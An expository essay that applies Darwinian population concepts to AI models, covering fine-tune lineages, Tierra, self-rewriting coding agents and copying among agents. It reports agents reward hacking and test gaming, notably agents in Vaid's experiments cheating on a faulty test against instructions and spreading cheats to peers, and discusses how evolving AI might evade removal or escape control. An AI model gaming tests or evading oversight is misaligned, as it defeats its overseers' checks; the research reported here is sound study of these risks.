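Methods that biologists designed for living species also work poorly when ancestors are still around. A standard tree puts every species at the tip of a branch because the common ancestors are extinct, but the original Llama 3.1 is both an ancestor and a model that people still use. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) makes this criticism of PhyloLM, an earlier method that needs only the models' outputs but cannot show which model came from which. MoTHer can show this,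 but it needs the weights.

### Many births but few long lineages

Of the 191,072 fine-tunes that Laufer and colleagues studied, 40,922 had a recorded grandparent and 10,965 a recorded great-grandparent. Nearly four in five were therefore made directly from a model at the root of a family tree. Some trees reach almost 40 generations, but most are wide and shallow. Recent models have had little time to be fine-tuned themselves, so the shares with a recorded grandparent or great-grandparent may rise.

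Wei and colleagues measured how often an offspring takes over from its parent. For each of 29,286 models with both a parent and offspring, they looked at the new models that people made in the following 90 days and calculated

(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

where X is the number built on the model but not its parent, Z the number built on the parent but not the model, and Y the number built on both. The score is 1 if everyone moves to the new model and −1 if everyone stays with its parent. The average was −0.53, and −1 was the most common result. Positive scores became frequent only among models with roughly 150 or more direct derivatives.

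Selection among derivatives can produce less if most developers start from the original model, because a useful change in one fine-tune then rarely combines with one in the next.

The population as a whole changes mainly when companies release new base models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked new derivatives of about 1,500 prominent language models. In December 2023, 57 per cent of these derivatives were derived from models made by the French company Mistral. Meta's Llama models led with 44 per cent in August 2024, and Qwen had 69 per cent by February 2026.

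### Quality, reputation and luck

Wei and colleagues found that the number of derivatives per model roughly follows a power law, in which most models have few or no derivatives and a handful have thousands. Such inequality can arise even if the leading models are no better than the others. Suppose two identical models have one derivative each, and each new developer builds on one of them, with probability proportional to the number of derivatives it already has. In the long run, the first model's share of derivatives is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In half of all cases, one model ends up with at least three times as many derivatives as the other. S is 0 in every case because the models are identical.

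*Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) fitted the growth in each model's number of fine-tunes with three parameters borrowed from research on scientific citations: immediacy, longevity and relative fitness. The fit was good for most models. But the fitness parameter comes from the same growth curve it describes, so a high value does not show whether quality or fame produced the growth.

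Most studies of popularity count downloads or likes instead of derivatives. Wu and colleagues used 31 features to compare the most popular tenth of 66,909 models with the least popular 80 per cent. When popularity was measured by downloads, their best classifier ranked a random popular model above a random unpopular one 86 per cent of the time. The most useful feature was the length of the model card. The median was 451 words for popular models and 234 for unpopular ones. A good description may attract users, but developers may also write more about models that already have users. None of the 31 features measured how well the model worked.

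In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) tested more than 2,000 models from four families on the same questions, looking for obscure ones that beat the most downloaded 1 per cent of their family. One in the Llama 3.1 family raised the score on mathematics problems from 83.2 to 96.0 per cent, and the best in the Mistral family raised it from 40.6 to 80.7 per cent. These models cost no more to run than their popular relatives, but 22 of the 24 winners had no description of relevant test results, so users could hardly have known about them.

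The best of several hundred models will look good partly by luck. In one Qwen family, the winner's overall advantage was only 0.8 percentage points on 2,500 questions, or about one standard error. The gains in mathematics are too large for luck to explain. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) also found a very weak correlation between popularity and performance, though it points out that people may download a mediocre all-round model because it suits a special task.

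Size is an intrinsic trait with a large effect on downloads. Lambert and Brand estimate that a model with 1.5 billion weights routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, because small models are cheaper to run and software developers load them in automated tests. They therefore compare each model with the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age. After 180 days, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had about 20 times as many downloads as its benchmark, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below its own. OpenAI's fame may have contributed to the difference.

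A licence is extrinsic to a model, because a developer can change it without changing the weights. Lambert and Brand credit Llama 3's success partly to its permissive licence and partly to its range of sizes, an intrinsic feature. Early release helps a model accumulate derivatives, but Mistral's and Meta's early leads did not last. Chinese open models overtook American ones in blind comparisons by users in December 2024 and in total downloads the following summer, which is consistent with quality having an effect.

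S therefore seems higher between families than within them. Developers move to a better base model, but within a family they mostly take the official version. In the smaller Qwen family that Kahana and colleagues studied, two official versions had over 80 per cent of the downloads.

### Competition without extinction

An unpopular model can stay on the server indefinitely, whereas a possum that finds no territory may die without offspring. Kahana and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the models on Hugging Face get 15 or fewer downloads a month. Storing these models takes almost nothing away from the others, so poor variants can accumulate beside good ones, and one of them can become the parent of a new model years later.

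Attention is scarcer. Hugging Face lets users sort models by downloads or likes, and only one model can top each list. Computing power is scarce too, since someone who can afford only one training run has to choose one base model. Both shortages could raise α, but market share figures do not show by how much. Llama's share of new derivatives fell from 44 to 11 per cent, but if the total number of new derivatives had quadrupled, Llama would have been gaining as many as before.

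Downloads suggest that many of the less successful models kept spreading, much like Australia's less fit rabbits. In the year to March 2026, cumulative downloads rose from 97 million to 1.15 billion for Chinese models and from 177 million to 723 million for American ones. Although the American models gained fewer downloads than the Chinese models that year, they gained about three times as many as they had in the previous sixteen months.

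Competition looks stronger when people pay to run models. OpenRouter passes users' requests to models hosted by many companies. Llama's share of tokens among its ten most used open models fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August. Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives in the following months, so a model can keep reproducing after losing most of its users in one market.

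### From a tree to a network

In a set of separate trees, the number of links equals the number of models minus the number of trees. The network that Wei and colleagues reconstructed has 685,139 models in 29,362 separate groups, so it would have 655,777 links if every group were a tree. It has 682,785. The 27,008 extra links, about 4 per cent of the total, rejoin branches that had separated. Most of them are in one giant group that contains 44 per cent of all the models.

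Merging is uncommon but greatly affects the shape of the network. Laufer and colleagues compare it to sexual reproduction and suggest that, if it became more popular, nearly all the models could end up in a single connected family. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that merged models' share of downloads among the most popular models fell from 3.8 per cent in 2023 to 1.3 per cent in 2025.

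Much borrowing leaves no link. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, started with a Qwen model's weights and learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. A tree based on weights would place it with Qwen, while one based on behaviour might place it nearer to DeepSeek. Developers also share datasets and training methods, which can give unrelated models the same new trait within weeks.

Bacteria show that such borrowing is compatible with evolution by selection. When a bacterium acquires a gene for antibiotic resistance from an unrelated one by horizontal transmission, its descendants inherit it. Where the drug is present, they outgrow bacteria without the gene, so selection makes it common. The rest of the genome still passes mostly from parent to offspring, so lineages remain distinct enough to compete.

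Adapters are the closest equivalent among AI models to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that carry many bacterial genes from cell to cell. Like a plasmid, which is separate from the main chromosome, an adapter is small, separate from the main model and usable in more than one host. Longpre and colleagues describe communities that built libraries of adapters for artistic styles, which users could apply to various versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. An adapter can spread through many models this way even if none of those models has an advantage over the others. Merging two whole models is less like bacterial gene transfer because it mixes everything at once.

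Boudry and Friederich hold that sharing weakens selection, while *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that transfer between lineages can speed up the search for better models as long as it does not change what counts as better. These views are compatible. If a useful method spreads from Qwen to Llama, the difference between the two families shrinks and selection between them weakens, but the method becomes more common.

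*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* also requires that models that perform better in use be more likely to have successors, a condition Hugging Face may not meet. One of the paper's experiments met it by design. A population of tiny language models learned from computer code, and each model's recipe fixed how much of that code contained brackets. The models that best distinguished valid code from code with scrambled brackets were the most likely to reproduce, and over 25 generations the average share of training code with brackets rose from 0.47 to 0.89. On Hugging Face, a model that is better at mathematics than the rest of its family may have almost no users, which makes offspring unlikely.

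## Digital organisms and agents that rewrite their own code

Programs that copy themselves can have descendants without anyone deciding to build on them, unlike models on Hugging Face. People have experimented with such programs for almost as long as there have been computers. *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) traces the first substantial experiments to Nils Aall Barricelli, who worked in Princeton from 1953 to 1956. In his simulations, patterns of numbers reproduced, exchanged parts and became parasites of one another.

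### How Tierra works

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the ecologist Thomas Ray (1991) describes Tierra, the best-known later system. It is a simulated computer whose memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with a single program, the ancestor, which is 80 instructions long and only copies itself. The ancestor finds its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves a block of memory that long. It then copies itself into the block one instruction at a time, sets the copy running and starts on the next copy.

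The programs take turns on the processor, and processor time and memory serve as their food and living space. By the time they have executed about 400,000 instructions, some 375 programs fill 80 per cent of the memory. A routine called the reaper then begins removing programs from the top of a queue, which new programs join at the bottom. A program moves up when one of its instructions fails and down when it completes certain difficult ones, so the reaper tends to remove faulty programs early and old ones later. Ray told the University of Delaware Messenger that without the reaper the programs would live forever and leave no room for new ones.

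Ray also made the computer unreliable. It occasionally flips random bits in memory, and it flips another bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. Some instructions sometimes give a result that is off by one.

### Parasites and their parasites

In Tierra, a short pattern of instructions marks the start of the ancestor program's copying routine, and another marks the end of the whole program. The two patterns differ in only one place. If a mutation turns the first into the second, the program measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copies only those 45. The offspring has no copying routine, so it cannot reproduce alone. However, programs can read and run each other's code, but not overwrite it. When the short program searches for a copying routine, it may find one in a neighbour and use that to copy itself.

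Ray did not design these parasites, but they usually appeared within the first few million instructions. They do no direct harm to their hosts, but they are shorter and so copy faster. When hosts become scarce, most parasites have none within reach, and their failed searches move them up the queue until the reaper removes them. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey.

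Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that some programs of 79 instructions then resisted the parasites, and that a parasite of 51 instructions evaded this resistance. Hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine changes the addresses stored in the parasite's processor, which from then on makes copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct. The survivors were closely related, and their descendants included programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only beside others like themselves. Cheats of 27 instructions later settled between these programs and intercepted control of execution as it passed from one to another.

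The parasites also kept the community diverse. Ray started one population with hosts of 20 different sizes and no mutation, and after 30 million instructions only the 8 smallest sizes remained. When he added a parasite to the same mixture, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite's.

### Tierra's place in Darwinian space

Fidelity of heredity (H) is high at Tierra's usual error rates, where between 3 and 8 per cent of the ancestor's offspring contain a copying error. The error rate per instruction is millions of times the rate per nucleotide in human cells, but most copies are exact because the genome is only 80 instructions long. But H can fall sharply. Some long runs had chaotic periods in which no program had offspring even of its own length.

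Those errors also supply abundant variation (V). Over several days, the system saved over 29,000 different self-copying programs in more than 300 sizes, all descended from one ancestor. Ray's experiments with the mutation rate show the conflict between H and V. When mutations affected half or all of the programs in each generation, the population often died out, an error catastrophe like the one early replicating molecules had to avoid. The programs became efficient fastest when mutations affected one in four, and communities were most diverse at one in eight or one in sixteen.

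Ordinary software does worst on continuity (C), because almost any random change to machine code breaks the program. Ray reduced this problem in two ways. Tierra has only 32 instructions, whereas many real processors use 32-bit instructions, which allow over four billion. And a program in Tierra finds another piece of code by searching for a matching pattern, much as molecules fit together by shape, so it does not need an exact address. Ray did not know which of these features mattered, because his first design worked. Tierra's fitness landscape is still uneven, and programs under pressure to become smaller got stuck at 22 instructions in some runs and at 27 or 30 in others.

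Intrinsic dependence (S) is high at first, because all programs have the same processor and memory, so differences in their success come mostly from their code. Ray tested this by growing pairs of programs together without mutation. Programs of 79 and 80 instructions coexisted, but a 93-instruction program lost to the 79-instruction one after about 6 million executed instructions. An 89-instruction program, which needed about 40 per cent more steps than normal to copy itself, disappeared in under a million. S is lower among the parasites, because two identical parasites can differ greatly in success if only one has a host nearby.

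Reproductive competition (α) is close to 0 while the memory fills, as it was for the first rabbits in Australia. Once the memory is full, α is close to 1, because the reaper has to make room for every birth.

These scores put Tierra near the paradigm region, and it has produced at least one intricate adaptation. The ancestor's copying loop takes ten steps per instruction, some of which only check whether copying is finished and return to the start of the loop. At the end of a run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found a program that copied three instructions on each pass, which reduced this to six steps per instruction. Programmers call this unrolling the loop. The program was less than half as long as the ancestor but had a more complex routine. Ray had not followed that run closely, so nobody knows the intermediate stages, but a single mutation could hardly have produced the unrolled loop.

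Still, nothing like an eye or a brain has appeared. Taylor and colleagues observe that many digital evolution systems begin with a burst of activity and then stop producing anything new of importance. In *Routes to Open-Endedness in Evolutionary Systems*, Taylor points to Tierra's very poor environment, where a program has few ways to improve other than copying itself more efficiently or exploiting other programs. Parts of real organisms also have mechanical, chemical and electrical properties at once, so a structure that evolved for one use can serve another. Simulated parts seldom have such spare properties. None of Godfrey-Smith's five parameters measures the richness of the environment, which may be the most important thing Tierra lacks.

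Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown began Avida at Caltech in 1993, building on Tierra. Its programs also copy themselves with errors, but experimenters can give extra processor time to programs that perform certain logical operations. Avida is more directed than Tierra because people set part of what selection favours, although it may score just as high on the five main parameters.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

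The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The individuals in this system are coding agents, each made up of a language model and code that gives it instructions and tools. The model's weights never change, so only the surrounding code evolves.

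The run starts with one simple agent that can execute commands and edit files. All later agents that work go into an archive, and each round begins by drawing parents from it at random, with a weight of

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of test tasks that an agent has solved and n is the number of its working offspring. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents that have had few chances. For example, an agent that solves half the tasks and has four working offspring has a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30 per cent but has no offspring has a weight of 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen.

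Next, OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes that change in a copy of its own code, and the modified copy is the offspring. The offspring has to solve some of ten simple tasks to show that it can still edit code. If it passes, it attempts fifty more, and the best agents attempt another 140. An offspring that still works joins the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. Test scores therefore affect how many offspring an agent has, but not whether it stays available as a parent.

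After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real bugs in open-source software. On the full version of Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new agents could edit single lines instead of replacing whole files, make several attempts at a task and use another model to choose the best attempt. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the system switched off. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a smaller set of tasks, of which the first agent solved 14 per cent.

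| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the greatest difference. Without it, a bad change became the starting point for everything that followed, and the agents hardly improved. Always editing the best agent also did worse than drawing from the whole archive. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a system that edited only the best agent would have abandoned both.

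These differences are probably real, since three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of only 2.3 points. But the full system also cost more to run, at about $22,000 on SWE-bench compared with about $10,000 for a version without self-modification or without the archive.

### Scoring self-rewriting agents

| Parameter | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine |
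|---|---|---|
| H | High | High |
| V | Random errors in a few per cent of births, over hundreds of thousands of births | A proposed change at every birth, but only 80 births |
| C | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| S | High, but lower among parasites | Fairly high |
| α | Close to 1 when memory is full | Births are limited, but no working agent is removed |
| Directedness | Low | High |

Inheritance is reliable because an offspring keeps all of its parent's code except what the parent edits. Variation is scarce by biological standards, but a language model proposed each change after looking at a particular failure. Of these changes, 51.3 per cent left an agent that could still edit code. Random changes to ordinary software would almost never do so well. The rest show that the fitness landscape has sharp drops, and Zhang and colleagues also found that different ways of writing the same feature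 could lead to very different scores.

The agent's code largely determines its test score, which raises S. But language models give varying answers, so some scores are lucky, and an agent's first working offspring halves that agent's weight in later draws, whatever its code is like. Both effects lower S. How well an agent's code works also depends on the model that runs it. The best SWE-bench agent raised the score of the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent, but the best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, added only about one percentage point when Claude models ran it.

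Competition, α, is the oddest of the scores. By one measure it is 1, because a run has a fixed number of births and each birth that goes to one agent is lost to the others. But agents that lose this competition stay in the archive, where every agent without a perfect score keeps some chance of being a parent, whereas losers in Tierra are soon removed. The archive therefore weakens the effect of competition, and the table above suggests that this helped.

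The agents also inherit the ability to write their offspring, as cells inherit the proteins that copy their DNA. In the version where the first agent wrote every change, the others depended on it to reproduce, as a virus depends on its host, and only 32.5 per cent of the offspring worked. When each agent wrote its own offspring, agents that became better at coding also became better at reproducing. The agents are still scaffolded reproducers, because a program the researchers wrote chooses the parents, runs the tests and maintains the archive, and the agents cannot edit it.

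### Successors in 2026

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the same idea to agents that do AI research. Their system, AIDE², evolves agents that improve other programs by repeated experiment. In an eight-day run, it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the average score on its hidden tests from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat Weco's on four sets of tasks not used for selection, including one on weather forecasting.

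On another set of tasks, the team measured reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The first agent did this in 55 per cent of cases and the last in 32 per cent, although nobody had selected for the decrease. Weco's agent did it in 39 per cent, but there were only 38 cases, so it differed from the last agent by about three cases.

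AIDE² has a much narrower population than the Darwin Gödel Machine. It edits only the best agent so far, so the 92 rejected rewrites had no offspring. This makes competition as strong as it can be and leaves almost no standing variation. It also gives luck more influence, since a rewrite that wins by chance on a noisy test becomes the ancestor of every later rewrite. Two other full runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

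The last agent has a trait that seems useless, a rule meant to stop it from choosing solutions that scored well by luck. When the team replayed the rule on later tasks, they found that it had never changed a choice. Selection acts on whole agents, so useless code can spread along with useful code, just as a neutral mutation can spread alongside a helpful gene.

In the main run, Weco's agent did all the rewriting, so the evolving agents did not produce their own offspring. Srikanth and colleagues tested separately whether one of the evolved agents was better at rewriting than Weco's. They did three runs of 50 steps with each as the writer, all starting from the same agent, and the average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for Weco's. They call the result inconclusive. It does not contradict the advantage that Zhang and colleagues found for self-modification, because their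 fixed writer was the weak first agent, while Weco's was a strong agent that people had spent years improving.

Other successors change how parents are chosen or what agents can edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants do. An agent with a poor score can therefore count as a success if its descendants do well, as Elm could in the earlier example once its derivatives had derivatives of their own. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while it works on a task. This is more like an animal learning than reproducing. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents lets agents edit the procedure that modifies them.

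The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) reports on the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the tests evolve alongside the agents and get harder as they improve. The team argues that a fixed test eventually limits improvement, because once agents have learned everything it can detect, it no longer reveals differences for selection to act on. In Tierra, parasites and hosts provided this kind of changing test for each other without anyone designing it.

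### Breeding or open evolution?

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes breeding, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystems, where selection arises without them. Tierra counts as an ecosystem, even though it runs in a sealed simulation. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry reports that Müller and colleagues see some current techniques as "edging closer" to an ecosystem and consider the Darwin Gödel Machine the most innovative of these. They stress that the machine's open-ended search also improves its ability to write code.

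Boudry disagrees and considers this breeding, however inventive the offspring are, because people chose SWE-bench and Polyglot, success on these tests largely determines which agents have offspring, and no agent reproduces on its own. Ray's papers support him on this point. Ray argued that when a simulator copies and selects individuals, its designers have fixed in advance what counts as fitness, whereas the programs in Tierra could evolve ways to succeed that nobody had thought of.

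The two sides agree on most of the facts about the 2025 system, and the five main parameters do not distinguish their positions. They disagree about which changes would count as movement towards an ecosystem. Taylor's framework can be used to classify each process by whether the evolving system carries it out, and can therefore alter it, or a fixed outside program does. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents rewrite their own code, but the tests and the choice of parents are fixed from outside, so Boudry is right that it is bred. However, Hyperagents and the Red Queen Gödel Machine each allow something that was previously fixed to evolve, which is the direction Müller and colleagues describe.

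Even a test that people have chosen may not stay fixed. In the AIDE² run, one task's scoring script crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the last agent's code includes a patch that prevents this. The patch was a repair, though Srikanth and colleagues note that the system could have exploited the fault instead. Still, selection kept a rewrite that altered how one of the tests worked, whereas dogs cannot change the criteria their breeders use to select them.

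Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeding would remain under control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that people have bred animals and plants for traits that do not affect who controls their reproduction, but are likely to breed AI for cognitive capacity, which may affect that control. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. But chess programs seem a weak comparison for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which selects for skill at changing software and whose tests and archive are themselves software. Zhang and colleagues evidently took the risk seriously, since they ran the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits and kept a record of every change. They found no sign of harmful behaviour.

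In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) see the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² as pointing towards what they call agent-directed evolution, in which a system decides for itself how to search for improvements and how much to experiment. Neither system does this yet, because people designed the procedure that selects among the agents, and the agents cannot change it.

### Computer viruses

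Unlike these agents, ordinary computer viruses spread without anyone choosing which copies succeed, and Boudry calls them the closest analogue to AI that has escaped human control. But most of them copy themselves exactly, so heritable variation (V) is close to zero. They are a marginal case because selection has little to act on. Their dependence on other people's machines does not make them marginal, since HIV depends just as much on its host's cells and evolves rapidly.

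Ray wrote that computer viruses and worms are capable of replication "but fortunately, not evolution". Copying errors would not help them much, because they consist of ordinary machine code, which almost any random change breaks. Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer partly so that its programs, which are only data to a real computer, could never become viruses that evolve.

Boudry mentions computer viruses designed to mutate their own code to evade antivirus software. Whether these form a better Darwinian population depends on what the copies inherit. Suppose a virus scrambles its appearance every time it copies itself. The copies vary, but a copy resembles its parent no more than it resembles any other copy, so H for appearance is zero. Antivirus software may remove the forms it recognizes, but the survivors' offspring will be as easy to recognize as before. If instead each copy keeps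 most of its parent's appearance and changes a little, forms that the software misses will become more common through natural selection, although only the virus's appearance will evolve.

Larger changes come from people who write new viruses or modify old ones. If each version counts as an individual, the population has plenty of heritable variation, but programmers supply it deliberately, as engineers do for successive AI models. α is probably low in either case, since one machine can carry several viruses and there are many machines.

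A computer virus that copies itself exactly also can't evolve resistance to removal, because it has no heritable variation. If 99 copies in 100 are removed, the survivor is identical to the rest and probably just happened to be on an unprotected machine. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to eliminate evolving AI would select for the ability to evade them, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This would apply to an agent that could both rewrite its code and copy itself onto new machines, because some of its survivors would owe their survival to changes that their offspring inherit. Boudry thinks it plausible that such systems will eventually spread, through an accident or malice. He expects a long arms race like the one between viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning for good.

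## Agents that copy from one another

An agent can copy a trait from another agent without any change to either's weights. It may reuse the other's code, adopt its prompt (a model's standing instructions on how to behave) or load one of its skills, which are files of instructions for a particular kind of task. The text or behaviour spreads without any agent having to reproduce. Tunes and tools spread among people in much the same way, and Godfrey-Smith worked out how his framework applies to them.

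### Copying rules and parentage

In *Culture and Transitions in Individuality*, Abrantes describes two kinds of population that Godfrey-Smith finds in culture. One consists of people. If parents teach their children to fish with nets, and net fishers raise more children, net fishing spreads by ordinary natural selection, with teaching as an extra channel of inheritance. The other consists of the practices themselves. Godfrey-Smith's example, which Dennett quotes (Dennett and colleagues), is playing a record turntable as a musical instrument. A few people see someone do it and start doing it too. Godfrey-Smith thinks it is almost, but not quite, accurate to call the original performance the parent of the later ones.

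Whether practices form a Darwinian population depends on how people choose what to copy. Someone who imitates their best neighbour copies whichever neighbour's behaviour earned the most. Each copy then has a single source, so one performance can be the ancestor of a branching tree of later ones, and Godfrey-Smith accepts this as a Darwinian process. Someone who copies the most common behaviour is responding to many neighbours at once. The behaviour still spreads, but no single performance is the parent of the next, so the behaviours do not form a Darwinian population. They also do not form one when people work out what would have been the best response to their neighbours' behaviour and do that, even if nobody has tried it before.

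Godfrey-Smith imagines biological evolution producing individuals that copy the common behaviour, then individuals that imitate their best neighbour, and finally individuals that find the best response. The pool of behaviours would be Darwinian only in the second stage, when individuals imitate their best neighbour.

Having more than one parent is not fatal in itself, since most animals have two. Dennett adds that a child may need to hear a word three times before learning it, so the child's version has three parents. Extra parents can even help a trait to last. Suppose each newcomer observes n members of the population and has a probability p of learning a trait from each one that has it. If a share q of one generation has the trait, the share in the next is

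q′ = 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

Suppose each newcomer has n teachers, a fraction q of the population has a trait, and a newcomer copies the trait from each teacher who has it with probability p. While the trait is rare, a newcomer's chance of acquiring it is roughly npq, so the trait spreads only if np is greater than 1. If p is 0.3, the trait dies out when each newcomer has one teacher, but settles at about 81 per cent of the population when each has six. Learning from many others makes descent harder to trace but helps a trait persist.

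Godfrey-Smith's *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop*, a summary of a 2014 meeting, places cultures on three axes of their own: comprehension, centralization and saltation (change by large jumps). Culture is more Darwinian when all three are low. If people understand their options well and choose wisely, good practices can recur and improve without imitation and selection. A highly centralized society can still change by trial and error, but it then resembles a single learner more than a population. A company that writes what its agents learn into one memory for all later copies also resembles a single learner in this way.

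### Cheating in teams of agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on copying among agents, with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Most agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or to write code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent typically wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

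When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, each agent could read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled this code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. When the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated.

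Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. The remaining agents each saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Where they posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached 12 per cent.

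### Selection or contagion?

The answer depends on what we count as an individual. No agent in the networks died or had offspring, so each agent's only successor was itself in the next round. If agents are the individuals, every wᵢ in the Price equation is 1, the covariance is zero, and the transmission term accounts for the whole rise in cheating. In that case cheating spread by contagion, as a cold spreads through an office without changing who works there.

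But viruses reproduce when a cold spreads, and the agents' solutions can be treated as reproducing too. A solution has offspring when other agents read it and copy it. In the networks with silent honest agents, the number of cheating solutions grew by a factor of about 1.4 each round, while honest solutions became rarer. Each agent submitted one solution per round, so every additional cheating solution replaced an honest one, and reproductive competition (α) was 1.

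Fidelity of heredity (H) is harder to estimate. The rates for the teams give a slope of 0.94 − 0.04 = 0.90. This is probably too high, because teammates worked on the same problem and agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems than on others. Vaid avoided this difficulty in another experiment by planting records with different numbers of accepted cheats. Increasing the number from none to one raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna (a slope of 0.52), from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 (0.77) and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra (0.41). Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, so its slope is 0. The heredity of a cheat therefore depends heavily on the model that reads it.

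These slopes measure only whether an agent cheats, and agents may not pass on the details of a cheat at all. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, argue that models of cultural selection have left out the constructive side of transmission, in which people rebuild a practice instead of copying it. If each agent sees that cheating is possible and then works out its own method, a small improvement in one agent's cheat will not reach the next agent, and selection cannot accumulate such improvements.

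The lines of descent were also short. In one test, agents went on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat in their first record, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so the slope fell from 0.38 to 0.07. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

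Intrinsic dependence (S) is mixed. The automatic check labelled a cheat "accepted" because of what its code did, so this part of the environment responded to an intrinsic trait. But the same code attracted fewer imitators when only its label, which is extrinsic to the code, was changed.

The solutions thus meet Lewontin's conditions, at least for a few rounds, but the population is marginal because selection has only two types to act on, cheating and honest, and cheating can arise without a parent. In the team experiment, 133 of 408 agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that the check would accept code that passed the visible tests.

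Whole teams could also form a population. Abrantes argues that conformity, which spoils descent among behaviours, can make groups more Darwinian because it makes the members of each group alike and preserves differences between groups. This might happen in small teams of agents. If each agent independently has a one-in-three chance of cheating in the first round, about a fifth of four-agent teams will have no cheater, and most members of those teams will probably stay honest. Fewer than one in 500 sixteen-agent teams will have no cheater, so almost all teams of that size will end up the same.

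Selection among teams would also require someone to start new teams from the records of successful ones, which did not happen in these experiments. Abrantes disagrees with Godfrey-Smith, suggesting that persistence might count as a kind of reproduction for cultural groups.

### Generations of strategies

Researchers can supply the missing births themselves. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. The group grows rich if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping what it has. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived and six new ones replaced the rest. Each new agent read the six survivors' strategies and scores, then modified those strategies to make its own. Each run lasted ten generations, with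 five runs for each of three models.

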